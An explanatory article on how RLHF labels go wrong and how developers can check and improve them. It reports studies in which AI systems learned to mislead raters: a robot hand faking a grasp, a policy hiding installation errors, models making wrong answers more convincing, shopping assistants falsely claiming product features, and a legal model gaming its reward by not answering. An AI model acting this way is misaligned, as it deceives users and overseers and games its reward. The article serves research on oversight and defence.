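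Participants agreed with the existing labels on these pairs only 56% of the time. If random slips, equally frequent in both sets of labels, were the only source of disagreement, about a third of the labels in each set would be slips. Errors common to both sets would not lower the agreement.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found evidence of both noise and a shared bias. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another dataset, 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI model were, from 0 to 100. Those whose ratings varied more within a topic, relative to their own usual variation, rated harm 13 points lower on average. Removing these less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

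Random variation alone would not make one group consistently more lenient. But requests on the same topic can differ in how harmful they are, so some of the "inconsistent" raters may have been drawing sensible distinctions. The study also can't show which majority was right. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that consistency checks miss raters who misunderstand a criterion in the same way every time. They would also miss a rater who always prefers the longer answer.

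The third study is mostly about noise and the form of the question. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of answers, with two students judging each pair. Each student rated the two answers separately and also chose between them. A student's ratings implied the same preference as her direct choice only 60% of the time, counting "no preference" as a possible answer.

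The pairs on which students strongly disagreed also changed with the format, and the overlap was only about 25%. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that few pairs are ambiguous in every format, and that disagreement depends more on the task and the raters. With two raters per pair, however, chance alone can change which pairs show strong disagreement. A buyer can repeat part of this experiment cheaply by giving raters some of their earlier pairs in another format. The share of preferences that change indicates how much the labels depend on chance and the form of the question, but raters who share an error may repeat it in both formats.

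## What a model learns from labels that reward plausibility

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used an early form of RLHF to train a simulated robot hand to grasp objects. A person watched pairs of short videos and chose the better attempt from each pair. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be holding the object.

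In a picture from a single camera, a hand in front of an object looks much like a hand around it. The rater's choices were reasonable given that picture, and more comparisons from the same angle would have kept rewarding a hand placed in front of the object. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. Training on human comparisons also taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, using about 900 judgements that took less than an hour of a person's time. Judging by appearance worked well there because a video shows whether the robot has landed the backflip.

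### When raters see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe the problem mathematically. An attempt at a task has a true value G, but the rater sees only part of the attempt. She considers everything that could have happened, given what she saw, and judges the attempt by its expected value:

G_obs = sum of (probability she gives to each possibility) × (G for that possibility)

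When a rater compares two attempts, her choice follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with the score G_obs measuring how good each attempt looks to her. The reward model therefore learns G_obs instead of G, which measures how good the attempt actually is. With unlimited comparisons, the optimal policy under RLHF is the one with the highest average G_obs. The rater can see every word of a written answer, but not whether the claims she hasn't checked are true.

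In one example, an assistant has to install some software, and the rater sees only a log. The assistant can skip the installation, run it normally, or run it with a setting that hides error messages. A successful installation appears in the log with or without that setting. An empty log can mean that the assistant skipped the installation or that it hid a failure.

The table uses invented values. A success is worth 6 points, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −5 and skipping 0. Half of all installations succeed. The last two columns depend on how likely the rater thinks an empty log is to conceal a failure.

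| What the assistant does | True average | Rater's average, if she suspects 10% | Rater's average, if she suspects 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.5 | −4.5 |
| Installs and shows errors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0.5 | 2.75 | 0.75 |

Hiding errors earns the highest reward from a trusting rater, although showing them is actually better. At these values, hiding them keeps this advantage unless the rater thinks an empty log is more than 80% likely to conceal a failure. Once the policy always hides errors and never skips, every empty log conceals a failure, so her estimate should be 100%. But her estimate, like the weight on plausibility in the earlier formula, was set for an earlier policy. Lang and colleagues note that the gap between G_obs and G would close if the rater knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly, which they call unrealistic.

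Lang and colleagues distinguish two ways such training goes wrong. In deceptive inflation, the policy scores higher with raters than the truly best policy does, and makes them overestimate its work more. In overjustification, the policy makes raters underestimate its work less than the best policy does, but its work is worse as a result. Their example is a student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, which leaves no time to plan the next steps. A model that buries a correct answer under pages of reassuring detail would make a similar mistake. Lang and colleagues prove that a policy that scores highest with raters but is not truly the best must show at least one of these faults.

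The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. It describes the best policy after unlimited comparisons and doesn't predict how far an ordinary training run will go in that direction.

A developer who knew what raters believe about the part they can't see could correct for those beliefs. In small simulations, doing so produced the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. But the labels lack some information altogether. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was hiding errors, so the developer can't learn from any number of comparisons how much the rater would object to the hiding.

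### Readers and programmers who judged a trained model

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a language model better at convincing people when it is wrong. In the reading task, the model answers a question about a story of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argues for its choice. In the programming task, it writes a Python solution to an algorithmic problem.

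They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model for each task to imitate good examples, then used reinforcement learning with one of three rewards:

- For reading, a task-specific reward model, trained on verdicts from people who had judged answers and arguments without a time limit.
- Also for reading, a general reward model, trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two models' answers.
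- For programs, a simple rule that paid a reward if the program passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

The programming rule stood in for a rater. In a pilot, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The rule's verdicts correlated with people's at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one person and another. True correctness correlated with people's verdicts at only 0.49.

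Wen and colleagues then recruited two groups to judge the answers. The 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the story. The ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. Nobody knew whether the model had produced an answer before or after reinforcement learning, and nobody judged the same question twice.

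| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| False acceptance rate, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, readers gave the wrong verdict more than half the time.

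The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a shift towards harder questions can't explain the rise. With about 100 such questions per task and one verdict on each answer, the difference between two rates has a margin of error of about 13 points, which is smaller than the observed rises of 18 to 24 points.

The raters also put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's answers as the earlier ones. Readers used the full three minutes both times. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. Yet nine of the ten programmers made more errors on the trained model's answers than on the earlier ones, as did 71% and 76% of readers in the two reading experiments.

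Wen and colleagues drew on the answers and the raters' comments to describe how training changed the model. Before training, it often invented irrelevant evidence, or began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, its invented evidence was more relevant, its arguments were more consistent, and its mistakes in reasoning were subtler. The trained model's programs had fewer of the obvious weak points that people look for first and were harder to read, so raters had to rely more on their own tests. Wrong programs could pass every test a rater wrote. One such program passed only 27% of the full set of tests, while the earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58% but failed the rater's first test.

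As a control, the researchers trained the models on true correctness instead and had people judge the answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false acceptance rate increased much less. On the reading task, this was partly because the model's explanations were unconvincing and readers often answered "unsure", which counted as a rejection. The control suggests that reinforcement learning alone did not make wrong answers so much more convincing here. Training on correctness can still make answers harder to judge, as Kirchner and colleagues found with school mathematics.

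### What the reward model and the policy could not see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue that much of the effect may come from faults in the training code. Their article, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published on the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, reports two such faults on the reading task.

The reward models scored each answer without seeing the story. They received only the question, the two options and the argument, so they had little basis for a score except how convincing the argument sounded. The policy received only the beginning of the story, because the code cut it to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. The critics had GPT-4o compare the cut and full versions, and it classified 86–88% of the cut stories as lacking the information needed to answer the question.

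When the critics re-ran the original code, the reward rose and accuracy fell somewhat, as in the original experiment. But the policy chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The model supplied as the starting point for reinforcement learning already chose B 88.5% of the time. A policy that can't find the answer in its text does no worse by always picking the same letter and making up support for it.

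The critics then gave the full story to both the reward model and the policy, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts, and had the policy reason before choosing. The reward rose again, but this time accuracy rose too, from 49% to 72%. An appendix plot of accuracy during training shows a rise from 36% to 70%.

In another run, they kept the newer model and the new prompts but withheld most of the text. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story explains most of the improvement. But accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose, so the newer model or the new prompts had removed the decline. The critics define reward hacking, a policy's exploitation of flaws in its reward, as a rising reward with falling correctness, and they conclude that it had already disappeared in this run. By the standard of the original study, in which approval rose and correctness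 stayed flat, a rising reward with accuracy near chance would still be a warning sign.

The corrected run covers only one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward model, and it changed several things at once. The critics did not repeat the human study, so we don't know how many of the remaining wrong answers a reader with three minutes would accept. Even if the false acceptance rate had risen from 41% to 65%, though, the gain in accuracy would have reduced the share of all answers that were both wrong and accepted from 21% to 18%.

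For the programming task, the critics found that the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. They did not re-run the experiment without these limits.

### The authors' reply

According to Chandna and colleagues, the researchers behind the original study regard the flaws in the reward models as a deliberate part of the design, since people who judge answers in practice also have limited information. The study's first author told the critics that human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole story either. The critics respond that those judges had other help, including a tool that verified quotations. In a fuller reply, the researchers added that many developers have to cut long texts because they lack the computing power of the leading companies. The researchers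 also said they had never trained or prompted the model to deceive anyone.

The critics also object that the paper never mentions the missing text, which is slightly too strong. An appendix lists the inputs of the task-specific reward model, and the story is not among them. But the same list leaves the story out of the policy's inputs, even though the policy received part of it, so a reader could easily have taken both omissions for shorthand.

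The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the policy. A reward model without the story resembles a rater with no time to read it, although readers in the study could read about 750 words in three minutes, a fifth of an average story, and the reward model had none of it. The policy has no such parallel, because a developer who wants a model to answer questions about a document will normally supply the document.

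The people who provided the labels for the task-specific reward model had no time limit, so haste did not cause the problem in that experiment. Even with perfect labels, a reward model without access to the story would have had trouble learning why the right answers were right. The programming experiment is closer to the situation of a hurried rater, because its reward came from the kind of quick test that raters ran themselves.

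### What survives the critique

The false acceptance rates before reinforcement learning don't depend on the disputed training. Readers with three minutes accepted 41% of the starting model's wrong answers on one set of questions and 47% on another. Programmers with ten minutes accepted 30% of wrong answers. Readers might accept more wrong answers from current models, since the starting model sometimes contradicted itself halfway through an argument.

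The critique casts doubt on how often ordinary training produces a model like this one, but the higher rates after training still measure how people respond to its answers. Careful readers with the story in front of them accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers, whatever caused the model to write them.

Both sides agree that training on human feedback can reward a model for misleading people. The critics think this is clearly true and say it has happened in products trained on feedback from users. But they doubt that the study shows how strong the effect is when paid raters supply the labels.

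Comparing the original and corrected runs suggests that the incentive to sound convincing matters most when the policy can't easily score well by being right. In the original run, the policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so arguing more convincingly was almost the only way to raise the score. In the corrected run, both models had the story, and answering correctly became a good way to score.

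Rewards with no outside source of truth often fail in other settings too. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes training models with rewards based entirely on their own outputs, such as whether an answer matched the majority of the model's attempts. Under prolonged training, most of the models learned to score well without getting better at the task. Only models specialised in mathematics improved, and only with the majority-vote reward, perhaps because their majority answer was right often enough to be a useful guide.

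This can happen even when the policy can see the truth. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping assistants that could see a table of each product's features, while the customer could see at most the price. An AI model played the customer and rated the assistant's service before finding out whether the product met the customer's needs. During training, satisfaction rose steadily while the real value of the purchases fell below zero, so customers would have done better to buy nothing. In one case, the trained assistant said that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

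When the simulated customers learned what they had bought before giving their ratings, satisfaction and real value rose together. The policy had nearly the same information in both versions, so the difference came from what the rater knew. Real people also made better purchases and were more satisfied when they used assistants trained on these later ratings. But the training labels came from simulated customers, and real customers may be more suspicious.

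*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), by the same group, examines what the assistants trained on immediate ratings said about the feature a customer had asked for. The table shows how often one of the assistants claimed that the cheapest product had that feature.

| What the assistant's information showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
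| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to answers on a multiple-choice question. These estimates changed much less than the model's claims did. The researchers conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it. Multiple-choice probabilities are an indirect measure of belief, but if the conclusion is right, a model can still score well on a knowledge test while its answers to customers get worse.

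### Plotting approval and correctness through training

A developer can detect this kind of drift by measuring approval and correctness separately while training is under way:

1. Before training, set aside prompts for which reference verdicts are affordable. Keep them out of the training data for both the policy and the reward model.
2. At regular checkpoints, have the policy answer all of these prompts.
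3. Record the reward model's score, the raters' verdict under their usual conditions, and the reference verdict.
4. Plot the three averages against training time.

The next table gives invented results for two training runs. In both, raters reject 20% of correct answers. The share of incorrect answers they accept stays at 30% in run 1 and rises from 30% to 60% in run 2.

| Checkpoint | Run 1: correct | Run 1: approved | Run 2: correct | Run 2: approved |
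|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 55% | 50% | 55% |
| Middle | 60% | 60% | 50% | 62.5% |
| End | 70% | 65% | 50% | 70% |

A developer who looked only at approval would choose run 2, which has made no progress. In run 1, approval rises half as much as correctness, because raters had already accepted some of the wrong answers that the policy replaced with right ones.

With 200 prompts, the difference between two checkpoints has a margin of error of up to about ten percentage points, though using the same prompts for both usually narrows it. Each rater should judge a given question only once and see answers from different checkpoints in mixed order. The developer should also compare false acceptance rates on questions that the policy got wrong at both checkpoints, as Wen and colleagues did.

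The correctness curve is the most expensive part to measure, since five checkpoints with 200 answers each require 1,000 reference verdicts. Problems with automatic tests or known answers cost much less to check, but the policy may behave differently on questions that lack them. A developer can use these problems at every checkpoint and pay experts to judge the other questions only at the beginning and end.

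A model can drift away from correctness early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracks a legal reasoning model at three checkpoints within the first tenth of its training. The reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The model had learned to get a higher reward by not committing to an answer. Missing answers therefore appear to account for much of the decline, so developers should count them separately from wrong answers.

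In other cases, the reward still tracks correctness after training. *EvidenceRL* (2026) tests a reward that scores a model's medical diagnosis by how similar the phrase is to the correct diagnosis. When the reward counted a diagnosis as correct, an AI judge agreed 98.0% of the time for trained models and 97.2% for untrained ones, so training had not taught the models to exploit the measure. Most raters of open-ended answers, however, don't have a correct answer to compare against.

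Testing a policy on fresh prompts is not enough to show that its answers have improved if the judge used in training also scores the test. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) reports that reward rose on held-out prompts as well as on training prompts, which is good evidence that the policy hadn't merely memorised its training set. But reward would also rise on both sets if the policy had learned to write answers that the judge overrates. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't yet measured whether people agree with the judge.

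Spot checks by the developer's own staff are also weak evidence, because convincing errors can mislead staff as easily as they mislead raters. Wen and colleagues tried a detector based on a model's internal activations. It had been almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on the programs from their experiment.

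A developer can also check whether reward scores keep their meaning as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) proposes that about 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 should be correct, and that this should remain true throughout training. If the share drops to 60% at a later checkpoint, the reward has become less trustworthy, even if its average is still rising. This check doesn't work for Bradley–Terry scores, because they are only meaningful for answers to the same prompt. The developer can instead repeat the earlier test on pairs of right and wrong answers, using new answers from each checkpoint.

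## Giving raters help with checking, or replacing their verdict

A buyer whose raters accept too many wrong answers can give them help, often from another AI model, or replace their verdict with another check, such as a set of tests. Help is worth paying for if it makes raters more likely to catch a wrong answer, but it may only make them more confident in a mistaken verdict.

Overall accuracy doesn't show whether a helper model is helping raters check answers or replacing their verdict. Suppose raters are right 55% of the time on their own, and the model is right 75% of the time. If they copy its verdict every time, their accuracy rises to 75%, but they miss every error that the model misses. The buyer therefore needs to know the raters' accuracy separately for items where the model is right and items where it is wrong.

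### Critiques that point out flaws

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested this kind of help on summaries that each covered one aspect of a longer text. Each task had a summary by a model, an honest one by a person, and one in which the same person had deliberately hidden a flaw. Raters listed all the faults they could find, with no time limit. Some worked alone, and others saw eight critiques by a model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

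The people who had hidden the flaws then judged whether the raters had found them. Raters working alone found 27% of the flaws, and those with critiques found 45%. The 18-point difference has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the critiques probably helped, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

Assisted raters also made more invalid complaints. The averages imply a rise from about 0.23 to 0.39 per misleading summary, because raters made more complaints overall and the share that were valid hardly changed (73% without critiques and 71% with them). Raters edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted, so they may have passed on some of the model's mistakes without much scrutiny.

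The experiment gives no false alarm rate, because every misleading summary had a flaw. Raters found fault with 54% of the model's own summaries when working alone and 78% when given critiques, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Many of the extra complaints were about minor faults or omissions. Without reference verdicts, we can't tell how many of those summaries deserved the lower ratings.

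The critiques also left out flaws that the model could apparently detect. When Saunders and colleagues asked it only whether an answer was flawed, it did better than its critiques suggested. A rater should therefore not treat a lack of criticism as evidence that an answer is correct. CriticGPT, which OpenAI built two years later for code, also found more bugs but made more false reports.

### Debate between two models

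A critique is itself a claim that a rater may be unable to check. In a debate, a second model has a reason to attack a false claim. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with questions about science-fiction stories:

1. Two copies of a model read the story. One argues for the right answer and the other for a tempting wrong one.
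2. They argue for three rounds, in at most 150 words per turn, and can respond to each other's earlier arguments.
3. Software marks each quotation that matches the story word for word.
4. A rater who has not seen the story reads the debate and chooses an answer.

For comparison, other raters worked with a single adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had earlier run a similar experiment on similar questions in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their debaters and advisers were mostly members of a university debating team, but they also tried GPT-4 in these roles. The table gives the raters' accuracy.

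| Who argues | Khan: GPT-4-Turbo | Michael: people | Michael: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one | 60% | Not tested | Not tested |
| One adviser | 78% | 74% | 80% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 84% | 78% |

Every debate had one right and one wrong answer, so these accuracies are also the shares of correct preference labels on such pairs. They apply to raters who can't read the source. A rater with the source and some time would be more accurate without a debate, so the gain from a debate could be smaller.

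In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters gave no advantage over a single GPT-4 adviser. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story per round as people did, and about a third of what it quoted in debates was repeated. Khan and colleagues had their debaters write 16 versions of each argument and used the one that another model rated most persuasive. They also screened their raters, cutting the group from 30 to 21, so a buyer shouldn't expect 88% accuracy from an untested workforce.

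Khan and colleagues found that AI models acting as raters became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive. Persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent, but it helped single advisers more when they argued for the wrong answer. An ordinary answer with its own explanation resembles a single adviser, because nobody argues the other side.

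Debates take time. Khan and colleagues report over a thousand hours of work for 6,476 judgements of all kinds, an average of at least nine minutes each. Stopping a debate early can defeat its purpose. In a quarter of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the rater had stopped after the opening statements, before either side could answer the other.

### Quotations and arguments

An argument for each answer is not enough to help a hurried reader. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave crowdworkers 90 seconds with a passage of about 5,000 words. One group saw only the passage, a second also saw short extracts that people had chosen to support each answer, and a third saw the extracts together with an argument for each answer.

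The extracts improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further, and the group with extracts alone did best. The writers earned a bonus whenever a reader chose their answer, which gave them a reason to argue well for wrong answers. They never saw the opposing argument, so they could not rebut it. Parrish and colleagues suggest that debate may need more than one round to be useful.

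Khan and colleagues found something similar when they varied what an AI rater could see. The rater did worst when it saw arguments without quotations, and much better with quotations alone than with both. Without verified quotations, a debater can invent a version of the story in which its answer is right.

These results suggest that a buyer should first pay for help that shows raters the relevant evidence. For a cited claim, software could open the source and display the closest passage, which in the Webb example would cut a five-minute check to about a minute. But the evidence must be authentic and fairly selected. A passage chosen only because it supports the answer can mislead a rater as much as an argument can, which is why the extracts in these experiments covered both sides.

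The 80 crowdworkers in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* relied too heavily on a model's explanations when the explanations were wrong. The researchers conclude that an explanation may not be a reliable replacement for reading the source passages.

### Help from a model that is usually right

Raters often know that a model is usually right, which gives them a reason to defer to it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four questions each on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The participants first answered alone, then questioned a chatbot known to give the right answer to three of the four, and answered again.

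Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, below the 75% they would have reached by copying the chatbot. They were right on 72 of the 192 questions that the chatbot got wrong (38%), which implies that they were right on about 82% of those it got right. The next table compares this with the single advisers in the experiment by Michael and colleagues. The 88% assumes that half of the human advisers argued for each answer.

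| Source of help | Raters' accuracy when it was right | Raters' accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human adviser (Michael) | About 88% | 60% |
| GPT-4 as adviser (Michael) | 74% | 87% |
| Chatbot, usually right (Recchia) | About 82% | 38% |

GPT-4 was poor at defending wrong answers when instructed to, so raters often noticed the answers were wrong. The chatbot in the third row, by contrast, gave wrong answers without being told to, and people expected it to be right. Even the 38% overstates the raters' ability to catch errors, because in 20 of the 72 cases the chatbot switched to the right answer during the conversation and argued for it.

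The conversations made people more confident in wrong answers as well as right ones. The odds people gave the chatbot's answer rose by a factor of about 4.5 when it was right and about 2.2 when it was wrong.

Half of the participants had read an argument for each answer before the conversation. They were 73% accurate overall, against 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. They were clearly more accurate on the questions the chatbot got wrong, but Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. They cite a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues in which AI judges also did better with two-sided arguments when the model was wrong, but did worse when it was right.

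If arguments help raters when the model is wrong but hurt them when it is right, their value depends on how often the model is wrong. For example, if arguments raise accuracy by 15 points in the first case and lower it by five in the second, they improve overall accuracy only if the model is wrong more than 25% of the time.

More time didn't solve the problem in a second experiment. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers $17.50 per question to research 48 questions for about 20 minutes each, without using AI. All first read a reasoned answer by GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up. Accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without. The research made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. The quality of the suggestions may explain why they didn't help, since experts thought only about 40%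 of them would point a non-expert in a useful direction.

Ten other people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers and were right 73% of the time. Their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and the best two did better than any of the 106 freelancers in the main experiment. Ten people are too few to show that hiding the model's answer helps, but the range suggests selecting good researchers could matter more than this kind of assistance.

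Anyone planning to give raters an AI helper should first test the AI alone. According to Recchia and colleagues, a 2024 review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two would have done alone. The combination usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, but it beat both when the people were better.

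The models in all these experiments are several generations old. A newer helper will probably be right more often, which raises overall accuracy even if raters just copy it. But its remaining mistakes may be harder to expose. Many of the people who caught the chatbot's errors did so by getting it to contradict itself, which would not work on a model whose wrong answers are consistent.

### Tests, answer keys and formal proofs

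For some questions, a developer can replace the rater with an automatic check of the policy's answer. The answer's plausibility then doesn't directly affect the reward, but each kind of check makes its own errors.

| Source of reward | Accepts a wrong answer if | Rejects a right answer if |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | No test covers the fault | A test demands something the request never mentioned |
| Reference answer | The answer matches a wrong key | The key is wrong, or the answer is in another form |
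| Formal proof check | The formal theorem isn't the intended one | The proof is valid but not written in the formal language |

Suppose a user asks for a function that rejects negative prices. The policy writes one that works, but its error message reads "price below zero" and the test requires "invalid price", so a correct program fails. If another attempt happens to use the required words, training rewards the policy for matching a detail the user never specified.

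Such faults are common even in well-known sets of tasks. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that test whether a model can fix problems in real software. It examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests, which reject correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set. The share may be lower among the tasks it didn't examine, since flawed tests are one reason models fail. OpenAI also estimated in 2026 that 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a similar set, are broken.

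Flawed tests can still be more accurate on average than hurried raters. One measure of accuracy is J, the share of wrong programs caught minus the share of correct programs rejected. Suppose tests catch 95% of wrong programs but reject every correct program on 16% of tasks. Their J would be 0.79, while a rater who catches 50% of wrong programs and rejects 10% of correct ones would have a J of 0.4. However, the tests' false rejections all fall on the same 16% of tasks, where no correct program earns a reward.

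A developer can audit tests the same way they audit raters, by trying them on programs already known to be correct or incorrect. The correct programs should come from several people, because one person's solution may happen to meet a requirement that the tests check but the task doesn't state. Inspecting tasks that every attempt fails quickly reveals tests that are too strict, but finding tests that are too lenient requires inspecting a sample of the programs that passed.

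Reference answers need similar care. A strict comparison may reject "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2", while a lenient one may accept a rounded figure where the exact value matters. Comparing final answers also doesn't check the reasoning. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a policy that guesses earns the reward a quarter of the time, and that reward also applies to whatever argument it wrote. Asking for the answer itself instead of a letter makes lucky guesses much rarer.

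For formal proofs, an expert can confirm before training that each problem's formal theorem is the intended one, and that single check applies to every attempt at the problem. If the policy writes the formal theorem itself, someone has to read each theorem it writes.

### Judging after the outcome is known

Advice often has no answer key, but its results may show whether it was good. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, simulated customers gave more useful ratings once they knew whether a product met their needs. The researchers call this hindsight simulation, because a program plays out the consequences and nobody has to wait for real ones. It works as follows:

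1. The policy gives its advice.
2. A simulated user acts on it.
3. The simulation reveals the result, for example whether the television has the promised resolution.
4. The rater, a person or an AI model, judges the advice in the light of that result.

The third step requires a source of truth independent of the policy's claims, such as a table of product features. If another language model instead simulates what happens to a patient who follows some medical advice, it may make the same error as the policy and show the patient recovering. The rater would then see false evidence that the advice was good.

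Labels based on real outcomes avoid this problem, but outcomes take time and depend partly on luck. Suppose good advice fails 30% of the time and bad advice fails 50%. Treating every failure as a sign of bad advice gives a catch rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 30%, so J is only 0.2. A buyer would need about four times as many of these labels as labels with a J of 0.4. But their errors come mostly from chance rather than from how convincing the advice sounded, so more labels bring the result closer to the truth.

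A buyer can use the same idea without a simulation when the outcome has already happened. For a forecast of last year's sales, for example, she can show raters the actual figures, but she has to make sure the policy didn't have them when it wrote the forecast.

### Letting raters answer "cannot judge"

When a form requires a choice between two answers, a rater who is unsure has to guess, and her guess is recorded as a label. A third option, "cannot judge", lets her report that her checks didn't settle the question, so the buyer can keep a guess out of the training data.

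Khan and colleagues' raters stated how confident they were in each verdict. In debates that the rater only read, keeping only verdicts with at least 75% confidence retained 65% of the verdicts and raised accuracy from 88% to 94%. The dropped verdicts must have been right about 77% of the time, so they were still informative. If errors are random, the smaller set is slightly less informative than the full one. Confidence ratings help when the uncertain pairs are sent to someone who can check them.

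Confidence is sometimes a weak guide to whether a verdict is right. In the human debates run by Michael and colleagues, verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time, compared with 84% for all verdicts.

Abstention also changes which pairs end up in the training data. Suppose 60 of 100 pairs are easy and raters get 95% of them right, while 40 are hard and they get 60% right. If they must judge every pair, they get 81% right overall. If they can abstain and judge only 57 easy pairs and 10 hard ones, with the same accuracy on each kind, overall accuracy rises to 90%. But hard pairs shrink from 40% of the data to 15%, so the reward model learns less about the questions where guidance matters most.

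A developer could give each remaining hard label more weight to restore the balance. This assumes that the hard pairs raters judged resemble the ones they skipped, which may be untrue. Raters feel least doubt about a wrong answer that looks right, so they seldom abstain on it. The remaining labels can therefore contain a larger share of systematic errors than the labels raters would have given to the skipped pairs.

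The buyer should pay the same for "cannot judge" as for a verdict, and ask the rater what she would need in order to decide. Another way is to ask for a probability and score it on test items with a known answer. Michael and colleagues ranked their raters by the rule

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer)

with a small deduction for each extra round. A rater who is right 70% of the time does best to say so. If she reports 70%, her average score is −0.88. If she reports 95%, it falls to −1.35, because each confident mistake costs her 4.3 points. A rater who always reports 50% scores −1.

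### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a buyer has $10,000 to label pairs in which one answer is right and the other wrong. A quick label costs $5 and a checked one costs $25. In 80% of pairs the wrong answer is ordinary, and in the other 20% it is unusually convincing. The next table gives invented rates, with the catch rate before the slash and the false alarm rate after it.

| | Quick label, $5 | Checked label, $25 |
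|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 60% / 10% | 95% / 5% |
| Convincing pairs | 20% / 32% | 80% / 10% |

The share of correct labels is again 1/2 + J/2. Quick labels are therefore correct on 75% of ordinary pairs and 44% of convincing ones, while checked labels are correct on 95% of ordinary pairs and 85% of convincing ones. The buyer could spend the money in four ways.

| Plan | Pairs | Ordinary pairs | Convincing pairs |
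|---|---|---|---|
| All quick | 2,000 | 1,200 right, 400 wrong | 176 right, 224 wrong |
| All checked | 400 | 304 right, 16 wrong | 68 right, 12 wrong |
| Half the money on each, pairs chosen at random | 1,200 | 752 right, 208 wrong | 122 right, 118 wrong |
| Quick for ordinary pairs, checked for convincing ones | 1,111 | 667 right, 222 wrong | 189 right, 33 wrong |

Quick labels alone would teach the reward model to prefer convincing errors. Spending half the money on checked labels for randomly chosen pairs only cancels out that preference. The last plan gives by far the best labels on pairs with convincing errors and still covers 889 ordinary pairs.

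A simple rule explains the result. If errors are random, the information in a set of labels grows in proportion to the number of labels times J². Quick labels are then better value if

J of quick labels / J of checked labels > √(price of quick label / price of checked label)

Here the right-hand side is √(5/25), or 0.45. For ordinary pairs, the left-hand side is 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, so quick labels are the better choice. For convincing pairs, quick labels have a J of −0.12, so they are harmful at any price.

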